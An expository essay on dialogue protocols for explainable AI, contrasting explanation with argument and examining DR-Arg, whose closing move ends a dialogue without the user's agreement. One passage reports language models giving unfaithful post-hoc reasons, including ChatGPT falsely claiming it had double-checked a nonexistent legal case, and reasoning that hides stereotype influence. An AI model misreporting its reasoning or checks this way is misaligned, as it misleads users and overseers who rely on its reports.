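# Understanding versus persuasion in AI explanation: why some protocols let the user go on disagreeing

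## Explaining an AI's conclusion and arguing for it

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Some of its researchers treat explanation as a dialogue, in which the user asks why the system reached a conclusion, the system answers, and the user can ask again. The designer of such a dialogue must decide when it ends and what counts as success. Success could mean that the user understands how the system reached its conclusion, or it could require that she come to agree with it. A user who follows the reasoning and still thinks the answer is wrong meets the first goal but not the second.

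In *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor consulting a diagnostic AI about a case from casiMedicos, a project in which volunteer doctors explain medical exam questions. A 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy comes to an emergency department after a few days of dark urine, with a high fever and a dry cough. The AI diagnoses autoimmune hemolytic anemia associated with a respiratory infection. In this type of anemia, the immune system destroys the body's own red blood cells. The doctor suspects acute leukemia, which would also account for the urine, the fever and the cough, and asks the AI why it diagnosed anemia.

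Suppose the system replies with a record of its processing that shows which findings it received, which of them raised the score for anemia, and which lowered the score for leukemia. The doctor can then trace how the system got from the patient's chart to its output. She may notice that it gave one blood test more weight than she would, or that it never received a result she has in front of her. Even if she still suspects leukemia, she has the explanation she asked for.

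In the dialogue that Bodlović and colleagues wrote, the system instead replies that anemia explains all the symptoms, while leukemia explains neither the absence of blasts (immature blood cells) nor the presence of panagglutinin, an antibody that makes red cells clump. This reply is about the patient. It succeeds if the doctor gives up the diagnosis of leukemia, and she can weigh it without knowing how the software arrived at its output.

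### The standard distinction

Argumentation theory, the study of how people give and test reasons, calls one kind of reply an argument and the other an explanation. An argument supports a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation tells someone why a thing she already accepts is so. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, distinguishes them by asking whether the statement the reasons are given for is an accepted fact. "Cows can digest grass because they have the right enzymes" is an explanation, since nobody doubts that cows digest grass. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, applied the same test to the claim that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because an O-ring failed. People had watched the explosion on television, so the O-ring failure is given to explain the explosion, not to prove that it happened.

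One fact can explain another while the second is an argument for the first. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, use the example of someone who walks into the kitchen and finds the cheese nibbled. The person can see the tooth marks, so they don't need an argument that the cheese was nibbled. A mouse would explain the tooth marks, which are in turn an argument that there is a mouse.

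Confusing an explanation with an argument leads to unfair criticism. If a man asks his bank to trust him because his friend Jones will vouch for him, and to trust Jones because he vouches for Jones, his argument is circular and gives the bank no reason to trust him. But some processes are circular, so an explanation of them has to be circular too. Bex and Walton give the example of a diabetic patient whose weight gain raises insulin, which raises appetite, which adds weight. A critic who called this a circular argument would be applying the wrong standard, because the explanation isn't meant to prove that the patient is overweight.

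Whether someone is explaining a conclusion or arguing for it depends on the situation in which they speak. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, takes an example from the psychologists Antaki and Leudar, in which a speaker connects hot water with the central heating being on. This explains why the water is hot to a listener who already knows that it is, but gives a reason to believe it to a listener who doubts it and knows the heating is on. Wording does not help much in telling the two apart, because "therefore" and "since" appear in both. Logical form does not help much either, because on the philosopher Carl Hempel's classic model, which Hahn and Tešić summarise, to explain a fact is to deduce it from a general law and particular circumstances, so every explanation has the form of an argument.

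### Who decides what is in doubt

Bex and Walton distinguish explanation from argument by the purpose of the move within the dialogue. They admit that this purpose can be hard to tell. In one of their examples, Allen wants the city to keep its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable, and Beth asks why they are so valuable. She may doubt that they are valuable, or she may agree and want to know what makes them so. Bex and Walton suggest asking her which she means.

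Dufour (2017), in *Argument or Explanation*, thinks missing information is not the only problem. Telling an argument from an explanation requires someone to decide whether the conclusion is accepted, and he finds no good reason to leave that decision to any one party. For example, he considers Pythagoras's theorem an eternal truth but his son can't believe it, so it is unclear whether he is arguing or explaining when he tells his son the classical proof. If the speaker's own certainty decides, the difference becomes one of temperament: "skeptics argue, dogmatics explain." If the speaker's view of the audience decides, a speaker addressing one listener who agrees and one who objects is explaining and arguing at the same time with the same words. Some people also have no opinion on the conclusion. Dufour reports that he couldn't classify a passage in a children's booklet about proteins, in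 which a "therefore" linked one statement to another, because he had no view on whether either statement was true.

The philosopher McKeon, in an argument that Dufour takes up, asks why the reasons in an argument couldn't invite understanding too, if an explanation is an invitation to understand. Gascón (2023), in *Tras la diferencia entre argumentación y explicación*, objects that the usual criteria for distinguishing arguments from explanations give no guidance or questionable results in important cases, and that they leave out practical argument, which concerns what to do. That omission is a problem for AI, whose output is often a recommendation, such as to operate or to refuse a loan.

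These objections mainly weaken attempts to sort finished texts into explanations and arguments. Dufour points out that McKeon's doubts concern the sets of sentences people produce, not the acts of explaining and arguing. A designer of dialogues is also better placed than a reader of booklets, because the software can ask the user what she accepts and record her answer before it gives any reasons. Dufour grants that it helps when people declare their positions first, though he expects hard cases to remain even then. A user with no opinion is surely one of them, and such users may be quite common among people who receive an AI's verdict on their loan or scan.

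### Two statements in one output

AI output makes the distinction between explanation and argument harder to apply because it presents two statements at once, that the system reached a conclusion and the conclusion itself. Suppose a system diagnoses a patient with hemolytic anemia. The doctor can see on the screen that the system made this diagnosis, but she disputes whether it is true. By Walton's test, reasons why the system made the diagnosis are an explanation, and reasons to believe the diagnosis are an argument. A single sentence, such as "because there are no blasts in the blood", can be offered as either. The doctor can understand completely why the system made the diagnosis and consistently reject it. She can also accept the diagnosis because of a good argument without knowing how the system reached it.

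Berman's (2026) doctoral thesis on explanation in dialogue, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, distinguishes explaining an event from explaining the basis of someone's judgement. When a doctor recommends surgery "since studies show" that it works best, the patient may take this as an explanation of how the doctor decided, an argument for having the operation, or both. The difference usually matters little. Berman then imagines a caseworker who rejects Oliver's application for sickness benefit, saying that he could do other kinds of work. The caseworker actually suspects him of faking, because there have been repeated reports of welfare fraud in his neighborhood. The stated reason may be a respectable argument for refusing, but it is a false explanation of the refusal. If Oliver appeals by showing that no other job would suit him, he is disputing a reason that played no part in the decision.

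Unlike an argument for a system's conclusion, an explanation of it must be faithful, meaning that it states the reasons that actually produced the output. This is a practical worry with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Berman notes that a model asked afterwards why it gave an answer can construct a reason that sounds plausible, and may even be a valid argument for the answer, but is not a reliable account of where the answer came from. In 2023 lawyers suing an airline asked ChatGPT whether a precedent it had given them was real. It replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, but the case did not exist. Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers helps only in part. Berman cites experiments in which stereotypes about race or gender swayed a model's answer, but its written reasoning did not mention them.

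A faithful explanation does not always produce understanding. Berman imagines a bank that scores loan applicants with a hundred decision trees, 88 of which vote no. A complete and perfectly faithful explanation would list every condition in every tree, but it would not help applicants understand the decision. Walton had seen the same problem in older expert systems, programs that reason from rules taken from human specialists. Many of them answered a why-question with a "trace explanation", the chain of inferences that led to the conclusion, which may not help a user who lacks the specialist's knowledge. What Walton calls a deep explanation also draws on what the user already knows, and the system has to work out what she is missing. Deep explanations are harder to build, but they come closest to what he thinks explanations are for, which is to transfer understanding from one party to another.

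### Kinds of dialogue

Whether a reply is good therefore depends on what the two parties are doing together. In 1995 Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by the situation they start from and the goal they serve. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces their scheme. Persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking matter here, while negotiation, deliberation and eristic dialogue (roughly, quarrelling) matter little.

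| Type of dialogue | Starts from | Main goal | What each party is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolving the conflict by verbal means | Persuading the other |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Spreading knowledge and revealing positions | Gaining, passing on, showing or hiding knowledge |
| Inquiry | Everyone's ignorance | Growth of knowledge, and agreement | Finding a proof or destroying one |

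A tourist who asks a shopkeeper for directions to the central station and leaves after hearing them is having an information-seeking dialogue. An inquiry is more demanding because it succeeds only when all participants reach the same conclusion. Agreement is part of the main goal of an inquiry, while Walton and Krabbe list it only among the side benefits of information-seeking. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) uses inquiry as the frame for a system in which medical experts work together.

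Explanation dialogue, which is not one of the six dialogue types, resembles information-seeking in that one party has something the other lacks, but its aim is to convey understanding. In Walton's example, Arlene knows how to use an office photocopier and Bob doesn't, and he wants to know how to copy one-sided originals onto both sides of the page. Her explanation succeeds when he is no longer puzzled, and there is no thesis he has to accept.

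Real conversations move between types of dialogue. The doctor in the anemia case first asks why the patient has these symptoms, which is a request for an explanation. When she then asks why it should be anemia and not leukemia, she herself shifts the dialogue by asking for an argument. Bodlović and colleagues think this is typical because doctors mostly want justification. Walton and Macagno consider a shift legitimate if both parties agree on the new goal or if the new dialogue helps the old one, and fallacious if one party slips into it to get its own way. By that standard, a system would be making an illegitimate shift if it answered a plain request for its reasoning with a case for its conclusion and let the user mistake the case for the reasoning.

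### Moves, rules and records

Designers need a few formal notions to build such dialogues into software. A locution is a type of move, such as a challenge, where the doctor asks for reasons to think the patient has anemia, or a concession, where she accepts that the patient has it. A protocol is the set of rules for which moves each party can make at each point and when the dialogue ends. In Bex and Walton's system, for instance, a party can answer a challenge only with an argument or a retraction, so an AI challenged on its diagnosis must give a reason for it or withdraw it. A commitment store is the public record of what a party has said and must stand by. After the AI gives its diagnosis, "the patient has anemia" is in its store but not in the doctor's. Each party also has a knowledge base, the set of statements it reasons from.

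The commitment store goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose work around 1970 founded the field. In his best-known system, a player could use a why-question only to request an argument. Bex and Walton therefore added locutions for requesting an explanation, giving one, admitting that one has none, and signalling whether one has understood. Under their rules, a player may argue only for a statement that is in her own store but not in the other player's, and may explain only a statement that is in both.

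In the anemia case, the doctor's and the system's commitment stores can both hold "the system concluded anemia", so the system may explain that conclusion. Only the system's store holds "the patient has anemia", so the system may argue for that claim, but it may not explain why the patient has anemia until the doctor concedes that the patient has it. The doctor responds to an explanation by signaling whether she understands it. Unlike a concession, a signal of understanding adds nothing to her commitments.

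Suppose the user follows every step of the AI's explanation and still says the diagnosis is leukemia. A protocol needs a rule for what happens next. In Walton's later formal system for explanation dialogues, closing the dialogue depends on whether the user has understood the explanation. *Argumentation-based Dialectical Reconciliation in Human-AI Interactions* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol that does not require the user to accept the conclusion. Other designs require agreement. The choice depends on whether an explanation should count as successful when the user understands it or when the user agrees.

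## A dialogue protocol that does not require acceptance

The protocol of Vasileiou and colleagues lets a doctor who understands the AI's reasoning but still suspects leukemia end the dialogue without conceding anything, once she has no questions or objections left. They call this type of dialogue dialectical reconciliation. They named their framework DR-HAI in the 2023 preprint and DR-Arg in the 2024 conference paper, *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*. The framework adapts model reconciliation, in which a robot explains a plan by changing the user's understanding of the task until the plan makes sense to them.

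### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it plans to pick up the block, tuck, drive, and put the block down. A user who doesn't know that Fetch might topple expects it to pick up the block, drive, and put it down, so tucking looks like a wasted step. The robot explains its plan by telling her one fact, that driving requires a tucked arm. Once she adds this to her picture of the robot, its plan is the shortest one that works.

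Formally, the robot and the user each have a model of the task, consisting of a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model but not in hers. An explanation is a set of changes to her model, each consistent with the robot's, and it is complete if the plan becomes optimal in her changed model. Listing every difference between the two models would achieve this, but the list might be very long, so Chakraborti and colleagues search for the smallest set of changes that is enough. In the example, the user never learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, because she doesn't need to know that to see why the plan is best.

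With a smallest explanation, the plan may stop looking optimal to the user if she later learns of another difference between the models. There may also be several explanations of the same size, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value them differently even where they are equal in theory.

According to the survey, the process aims to get both sides to agree on a property of the decision, such as its optimality. Only the user's model changes, moving toward the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user could respond by negotiating, for instance to get the robot's model changed, but they do not develop the idea.

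Vasileiou and colleagues dropped two assumptions common in this work. One was that the robot already knows the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues had admitted that a real robot would have to learn it, but assumed it was available so that they could concentrate on generating explanations. A robot that is wrong about what the user believes may correct mistakes she hasn't made and miss the ones she has. The other assumption was that the robot delivers its whole explanation in a "single shot". This may be enough for a simple decision, but a user who disagrees with the robot about many things needs to be able to ask about the reasons she doesn't follow. Vasileiou and colleagues also let her argue, citing psychology research which suggests that people understand a matter better when they argue about it.

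*On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) had already dropped both assumptions but kept agreement as the goal. In its sample dialogue, block *a* stands on block *b*, and the task is to put *b* on *a*. The robot plans to take *a* off *b*, put *a* down, pick up *b*, and stack it on *a*. The human thinks she can simply stack *b* on *a*. The robot replies that one has to be holding *b* first, so she proposes to pick up *b* and then stack it. When the robot replies that *b* must have nothing on top of it, she says she agrees and will correct her model.

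Under Dung and Son's rules, a dialogue succeeds only if the human's last response is "acceptable", meaning that the robot's plan is among the best in her own corrected model. In the sample dialogue, she accepts the plan while her model is still wrong about a third action, unstacking, and the robot has no way to notice. They therefore agree even though she has not fully understood the task as the robot models it. Son was also one of the five researchers who developed dialectical reconciliation, which does not require the human to accept the plan.

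### Arguments and counterarguments

DR-Arg replaces the models of planning tasks with knowledge bases in propositional logic, so it can handle any conclusion that follows from a set of propositional statements. The explainer's knowledge base contains what it knows about the task. The explainee's, which can be empty, contains what she thinks the explainer knows. Neither party can see the other's knowledge base. The dialogue is about a conclusion that follows from the explainer's knowledge base but not from the explainee's.

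An argument is a pair ⟨Φ, φ⟩, in which Φ is a set of premises and φ is the claim. It has to meet four conditions:

- every premise in Φ comes from the knowledge base;
- the premises entail the claim (Φ ⊨ φ);
- the premises do not contradict one another;
- no smaller part of Φ would entail the claim.

The last condition excludes unnecessary premises. If a party knows a, b, d and "if a and b, then c" (written a∧b→c), its argument for c is ⟨{a, b, a∧b→c}, c⟩. If d were added to the premises, it would no longer be an argument.

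Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises cannot all be true together, written Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂ ⊨ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The relation is symmetrical, so if the user's argument counters the robot's, the robot's also counters hers. The definition does not determine which is stronger. A stalemate is therefore always possible, and the protocol needs a way to end one.

Many argument-based systems for explaining AI use abstract argumentation, which represents arguments as points in a network and records only which arguments attack which others. Vasileiou and colleagues needed arguments with contents because they wanted to test their system on people, who must be able to read the reasons and build replies from them.

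### The four moves

The explainee always opens with a query about the conclusion she wants to understand. After that the parties take turns, with one move each, under these rules from the 2024 paper:

| Move | Who can make it | Conditions | What goes into the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query φ | Explainee | φ is a premise the explainer has used; she hasn't queried it before; it doesn't follow from her knowledge base | The query |
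| Support φ | Explainer | The explainee has just queried φ; the explainer has an argument for φ that it hasn't given yet | The argument |
| Refute φ | Either | φ is a premise or claim of an argument the other party gave; the speaker has a counterargument it hasn't given yet | The counterargument |
| Understand | Either | The speaker can make no other move | The word "understand", with no argument |

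Either party can build a refutation from statements in the other's commitment store, so the user can refute the robot using its own premises. Each party follows a fixed order of preference. The explainee refutes if she can, queries if she can't refute, and otherwise closes. The explainer supports if it can, refutes if it can't support, and otherwise closes. If several arguments would do, the speaker uses the one with the fewest premises. The dialogue ends when the explainee closes, but if the explainer closes, the turn just passes back to her.

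The closing move was originally called "agree-to-disagree". Vasileiou and colleagues explained in 2023 that they preferred this to "agree" or "accept" because their goal was "not to sway the user into agreement". Each party only has to acknowledge what the other has said and understand the other's perspective. Both drafts that use the name DR-HAI call the move "agree-to-disagree", and it became "understand" when the name changed to DR-Arg. The conditions for making the move and the reason for choosing it over "agree" stayed the same.

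### A dialogue in nine moves

The 2024 paper illustrates the protocol with two small knowledge bases made of letters. The paper doesn't give the letters meanings, but doing so makes the example easier to follow. Suppose a cleaning robot has decided to skip the kitchen (c), and its owner wants to know why.

| Statement | A possible reading | Whose knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| a | The kitchen floor is wet | Robot |
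| b | The robot can't drive on wet floors | Robot |
| a∧b→c | If a and b are true, the robot should skip the kitchen | Robot |
| d | Tonight's dinner party is off | Robot |
| d→¬e | If the party is off, no guests are coming | Robot |
| f | Nobody has been in the kitchen all day | Robot |
| f→d | If nobody has been in the kitchen all day, the party is off | Robot |
| e | Guests are coming tonight | User |
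| e→¬c | If guests are coming, the robot shouldn't skip the kitchen | User |
| g | The floor gets wet only when someone is in the kitchen | User |
| g∧a→¬f | If g is true and the floor is wet, someone has been in the kitchen | User |

The user queries c, the claim that the robot should skip the kitchen (move 1). The robot supports c with ⟨{a, b, a∧b→c}, c⟩, since the floor is wet and it can't drive on wet floors (move 2). She refutes c with ⟨{e, e→¬c}, ¬c⟩, because guests are coming and the kitchen has to be clean for them (move 3). The robot refutes e with ⟨{d, d→¬e}, ¬e⟩, replying that the party is off, so no guests are coming (move 4).

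This is news to the user, so she queries d (move 5). The robot supports it with ⟨{f, f→d}, d⟩. Nobody has been in the kitchen all day, so the party is off (move 6). She then refutes f with ⟨{g, a, g∧a→¬f}, ¬f⟩. The floor gets wet only when someone is in the kitchen, and it is wet, so someone has been there (move 7). The premise a was not in her knowledge base, but she took it from the robot's answer at move 2. The robot then makes the closing move (move 8), and so does she (move 9).

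The robot never answers the user's last objection, which uses one of the robot's own premises to attack its evidence that the party is off. Her reason for wanting the kitchen cleaned depends on whether the party is on. In an ordinary debate, she would have won this exchange. But the robot can't withdraw a statement under this protocol, and the dialogue still counts as a success. When Vasileiou and colleagues ran the same two knowledge bases under the rules of a persuasion dialogue, the robot failed to persuade the user.

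The published example stops sooner than the rules allow. At move 8 the robot could still use the user's own rule g∧a→¬f to argue that, since nobody has been in the kitchen and the floor is wet, floors must get wet in other ways too. At move 9 the user could still query a, which she has never asked about and which doesn't follow from her knowledge base. So neither party is entitled to close yet. Even if the dialogue continued to the end, an objection could go unanswered, because a party may not repeat an argument. If the user simply believes ¬c and the robot has already given its only argument for c, it has no reply left when she denies c.

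### Why every dialogue ends in success

Vasileiou and colleagues prove two theorems about the protocol. The first is that every dialogue ends. Both knowledge bases are finite, so the parties can build only a finite number of arguments, if rewordings of the same claim count as one. In the example they have eleven statements between them, which can form at most 2,048 sets of premises. Nobody may repeat a query or an argument, so the parties eventually run out of new ones. A party also always has a legal move, because the closing move becomes available exactly when no other move is.

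The second theorem is that every dialogue that ends is successful. The test for success adds the premises of some of the explainer's arguments to the explainee's knowledge base and removes as few of her original statements as needed to keep it consistent. The dialogue is successful if everything she queried follows from the revised knowledge base.

Once the explainee adds the premises of the explainer's argument for c to her knowledge base, c always follows. Those premises entail c, and in classical logic, adding further statements to them cannot change that. The procedure for restoring consistency cannot change it either, because it can remove only statements that the explainee held at the start. In the kitchen example, the robot has secured success on c by move 2. If the user adds a, b and a∧b→c to her knowledge base, c follows, whatever she says from move 3 onward. The same goes for d,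 because the robot used d as a premise at move 4.

The published proof's claim that all the explainer's arguments come from its own knowledge base is a little loose, because a refutation can also use material from the explainee. The proof still holds, because the arguments the explainer gives in support of a queried statement come only from its own knowledge base, and no others are needed.

The theorem therefore establishes very little about the quality of any particular dialogue. It holds even if the robot is mistaken about the wet floor, the robot leaves every objection unanswered, or the user isn't listening. It guarantees that the explainer has stated enough for the user to reconstruct its conclusion. This is useful, since a system that gives only vague reasons would not meet that standard, but it doesn't prove that the user has in fact reconstructed the conclusion.

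### The simulations

Every dialogue succeeds, so a success rate could not show whether dialogue works better than a single explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues instead measured how much more similar each method made the explainee's knowledge base to the explainer's. They ran the protocol between two programs, using 16 knowledge base sizes, from 200 to 800,000, and four levels of conflict.

They began each time with a random set of statements that contradicted one another, and removed just enough of them to make the rest consistent. The rest became the explainer's knowledge base. For the explainee's, they took the removed statements, added negations of some of the explainer's statements where they needed more conflict, and filled up the remainder with statements that both parties shared. The simulated explainee then asked about one conclusion that she could not derive herself. These are some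 of the results, each an average of five runs:

| Size of knowledge base | Level of conflict | Moves in the dialogue | Similarity gain, dialogue | Similarity gain, single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 9 | 9.95% | 9.10% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.53% | 0.83% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.10% | 0.75% |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 155 | 39.30% | 19.47% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 402 | 38.00% | 21.92% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 67.60% | 37.76% |

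Dialogue did better in 62 of the 64 combinations of size and conflict, and its advantage was largest where the parties had the most to disagree about. The single explanation did better in the other two, which are the second and third rows of the table. The 2024 paper says dialogue "consistently outperformed" the single explanation, but an earlier draft was more accurate in calling the single explanation's gains "generally lower". The two exceptions don't seem informative. Both dialogues were short, but other equally short dialogues beat the single explanation, and at a size of 20,000 the gain from a nine-move dialogue ranged from 0.10% to 2.49% depending on the level of conflict.

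The comparison favors dialogue because the score rises with the number of statements that the two knowledge bases share, while a single explanation in this tradition tries to change as little as possible in the user's model. The simulated explainee also takes in whatever the explainer tells her, adding its arguments from the most recent backward until everything she queried follows. She therefore usually reaches the answer to her opening question last, after absorbing most of the other arguments. In the dialogue of 556 moves, she updated her knowledge base 287 times.

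A laptop also took 863 seconds, more than 14 minutes, to compute the arguments for that dialogue, and no human user would wait that long. The simulations are good evidence that the protocol passes on more of what the explainer knows. To test whether people understand more, Vasileiou and colleagues ran a separate study with 97 participants.

### What the closing move records

Three users could reach the end of the kitchen dialogue in different states of mind. One is now convinced that there is no party and that the robot is right to skip the kitchen. Another can retrace the robot's reasoning but is sure the robot is wrong about who was in the kitchen. The third stopped following around move 4, still wants the floor cleaned, and can't think of anything else to say. All three make the same closing move, and their commitment stores record the same word with no further detail.

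An earlier refutation that the robot never answered suggests that the user still disagrees, but she may have changed her mind since she made it. A user who still disagrees but has run out of objections looks the same as one who has been persuaded. The change of name doesn't help either, because a persuaded user would have had to "agree to disagree" with a conclusion she shared under the old name, while a confused user has to declare that she understands under the new one.

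The trouble is that the conditions for the move concern only which other moves remain. In DR-Arg, a user can express puzzlement only by querying a premise, and only if the premise doesn't already follow from her knowledge base. If she knows each premise but can't see how they fit together, she has no move for saying so. Bex and Walton's system, by contrast, lets a user signal that she hasn't understood a particular explanation.

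The conditions also keep a user in the dialogue after she has understood the explanation. Suppose the owner fully understands the robot's reasoning at move 2, disagrees with it, and doesn't want to argue. The rules don't let her close the dialogue as long as she has an objection she could make or a premise she could query. This is harmless for a simulated explainee, but people want to be able to leave, and Vasileiou and colleagues let participants in the study with human users stop whenever they liked.

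A protocol could ask the user separately what she thinks of the arguments. Part of the same group did this in a later experiment, reported in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025). An AI assistant argued with people about whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company team-building event. After each of the assistant's arguments, participants rated their confidence in it on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, then chose one of three counterarguments. The researchers used the ratings to estimate what each person believed, starting with no assumptions about those beliefs and revising the estimate after every argument. They kept data from 184 people.

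Such ratings distinguish a user who has nothing more to say but gives the last argument a 0.1 from one who gives it a 0.9. But a rating measures belief, and a low one could come from a user who has seen a flaw or from one who is confused. The protocol also brought back agreement as a reason to stop, since the dialogue could end before its limit of five rounds if the parties agreed.

The robot's closing move is just as ambiguous as the user's. It may mean that the robot has answered everything or that the user has made an objection it can't answer, and in either case its knowledge base and decision stay the same. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that handles objections differently. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open,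 the user can accept the explanation or reply that the drawer is closed, in which case the robot corrects its own model. The system also doesn't need a formal model of the user, because a language model compares her question with the robot's knowledge and looks for the difference.

Vasileiou has since moved in this direction too. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) argue that users should be able to revise an AI's decisions as well as have them explained. In their example, a physician adds to the system's reasoning that the patient has a contraindication to the drug it was about to recommend, and the system recalculates which of its conclusions still hold. If DR-Arg worked this way, the owner's objection at move 7 could have changed the robot's conclusion about the party, and the kitchen might have been cleaned.

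## How other explanation protocols end

In the kitchen example, the robot never answers its owner's last objection, but the dialogue still counts as a success in DR-Arg. Under other protocols, the same robot could lose or draw.

### Persuasion protocols

A persuasion dialogue ends when someone gives way. *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) summarises an influential system by the logician Henry Prakken, in which every reply is either an attack or a surrender and the rules determine a winner at the end. If the robot claims that it should skip the kitchen, its owner can attack by asking why or surrender by conceding. If she asks why, the robot has to give an argument or retract the claim. She can attack the argument by questioning a premise or giving a counterargument, or surrender by conceding a premise or the conclusion. A concession adds a statement to the speaker's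 commitment store, a retraction removes one, and neither allows a reply.

In this system the owner cannot say that she understands the argument but still disagrees. The closest she can come is to concede each premise and keep attacking the conclusion.

Vasileiou and colleagues compared DR-Arg with a protocol by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud. *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005) restates its rules. The persuader asserts a claim, and the other party accepts it if she can. If she can't, she asserts the opposite, or challenges the claim if she can't do that either. Asserting the opposite reverses the roles, and she then has her own claim to defend. Anyone whose claim is challenged must state the premises behind it, and the challenger then accepts or challenges each premise in turn. If the challenged party has no argument to give, the dialogue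 fails.

What a party "can" assert or accept depends on its attitude. Vasileiou and colleagues made both parties confident and cautious. A confident party may assert anything it has an argument for, and a cautious party accepts a statement only if it has no counterargument.

In the kitchen example, the robot asserts c, that it should skip the kitchen (move 1). The owner has an argument against this, so she asserts ¬c (move 2), and the robot challenges her (move 3). She argues that guests are coming and that if guests are coming, the robot shouldn't skip the kitchen (move 4). The robot asserts that no guests are coming (move 5). She asserts that they are (move 6), the robot challenges that (move 7), and she can only repeat it, because her knowledge base contains nothing else to support it (move 8).

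Vasileiou and colleagues say the robot concedes at move 8 after failing to persuade the owner, but the move they list there is hers, and the robot doesn't concede anything. As a cautious agent, it couldn't accept that guests are coming, because it has an argument that the party is off. The exchange looks more like a stalemate. Either way, the robot has failed, because its goal was to get her to accept c.

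The dialogue also goes badly by the standard of understanding. The robot never mentions that the floor is wet or that it can't drive on wet floors. The owner answers its opening claim with the opposite claim, so she has to give reasons instead. She doesn't ask for the robot's reasons at move 5 either, so it never tells her why it thinks the party is off. By the end she knows that the robot disagrees with her about the kitchen and the guests, but not why. In the DR-Arg version she had the robot's reasons by move 2. The difference is partly due to the rules' order of preference, which lets her challenge c only if she has no argument against it. The rules therefore steer people who already disagree with a system away from asking for its reasons.

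Vasileiou and colleagues also ran the example as an information-seeking dialogue. The owner asks about c, the robot asserts it, she challenges it, and the robot gives its three premises, which she accepts one after another. Vasileiou and colleagues object that she has no opportunity to push back. That is slightly too strong, because under the rules that Cogan and colleagues restate, she could challenge any premise she couldn't accept. But she can't give a counterargument. She also may not belong in this dialogue at all, because the rules reserve it for someone who has no view on the matter, and she thinks the kitchen needs cleaning.

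Neither kind of dialogue suits a user who has an opinion and wants to hear the system's reasons. Cogan and colleagues argue that a persuader doesn't need to believe that the other party wants to settle the disagreement. The other party only has to cooperate, as people do with evangelists at the door to avoid giving offence. A user who just asked an AI system "why" could likewise find herself cooperating with persuasion she didn't want.

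### Explaining what both sides already accept

Walton's formal system for explanation dialogues, called CE, avoids the contest by starting from a statement that both parties hold to be true. The explainer asserts the statement, and the explainee asks for an explanation of it. The explainer then offers one or admits that it can't. The explainee replies that she understands or asks for more.

In the kitchen example, the topic would have to be the claim that the robot has decided to skip the room, not that it should. The owner's opinion of the decision would then not affect when the dialogue ends.

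The weak point is that people can say they understand when they don't. Walton's *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (2011) therefore adds a shift to an examination dialogue, which tests whether understanding has passed from one party to the other. For example, the robot could ask its owner what it would do if the floor dried before evening. She can correctly answer that it would no longer have a reason to skip the kitchen, and still think it should be cleaning now.

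Arioua and Croitoru extended CE in 2015. In their version, the explainee can say that she doesn't understand a particular statement in the explanation, or that the explanation as a whole makes no sense to her. In their example, which explains why coal is black, the explainee says she doesn't understand one statement, has it explained, and says she now understands it. Then she says that the whole explanation still makes no sense, so the explainer tries a different one, which works. DR-Arg has no move for saying that a whole explanation makes no sense.

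The system keeps a list of what the explainee has not yet understood. A request for an explanation puts a statement on the list, and a signal of understanding takes it off. The list has two uses:

- The explainer may not explain anything by means of a statement that is still on the list. This prevents circles, in which the explainee asks about a first statement, hears a second, asks about that, and is given the first again.
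- The dialogue counts as successful if the list is empty when it ends. If the explainer has to admit that it has no explanation for the topic, the dialogue ends with the topic still on the list.

Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that an empty list doesn't guarantee that the explainee has understood. They also forbid her to take back a signal of understanding. They argue that a prudent party says she understands only when she is sure, but they grant that people can have an illusion of understanding and might deserve a second chance. Forbidding retraction seems the wrong choice for a system with human users, because a person often discovers that she hasn't understood an explanation when she tries to use it, after she has said she understands.

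The explainee may also understand a statement but doubt it. In the coal example, one of the reasons is that the earth is more than a million years old. If she finds this implausible, the dialogue can shift into an argument under Prakken's rules, in which the explainer defends the statement. In the example, the explainer gives two arguments and she concedes. The explanation dialogue then resumes where it left off.

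If the explainer wins the argument, the disputed statement comes off the list of things the explainee hasn't understood. If it doesn't win, the statement stays on the list, and if the dialogue ends there, the explanation counts as unsuccessful. But an explainee who believes that the earth is a few thousand years old already understands the claim that it is older before the argument starts, and the system would credit her with understanding it only after she lost. So for any statement the explainee disputes, the list records whether she has accepted it rather than whether she has understood it.

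### A protocol with a draw

*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2025) describes a protocol with a move that lets the user end the dialogue in open disagreement. The protocol combines persuasion, information-seeking and the less familiar query dialogue, in which one party challenges the other's answers because she is more interested in the arguments than in what the other party believes.

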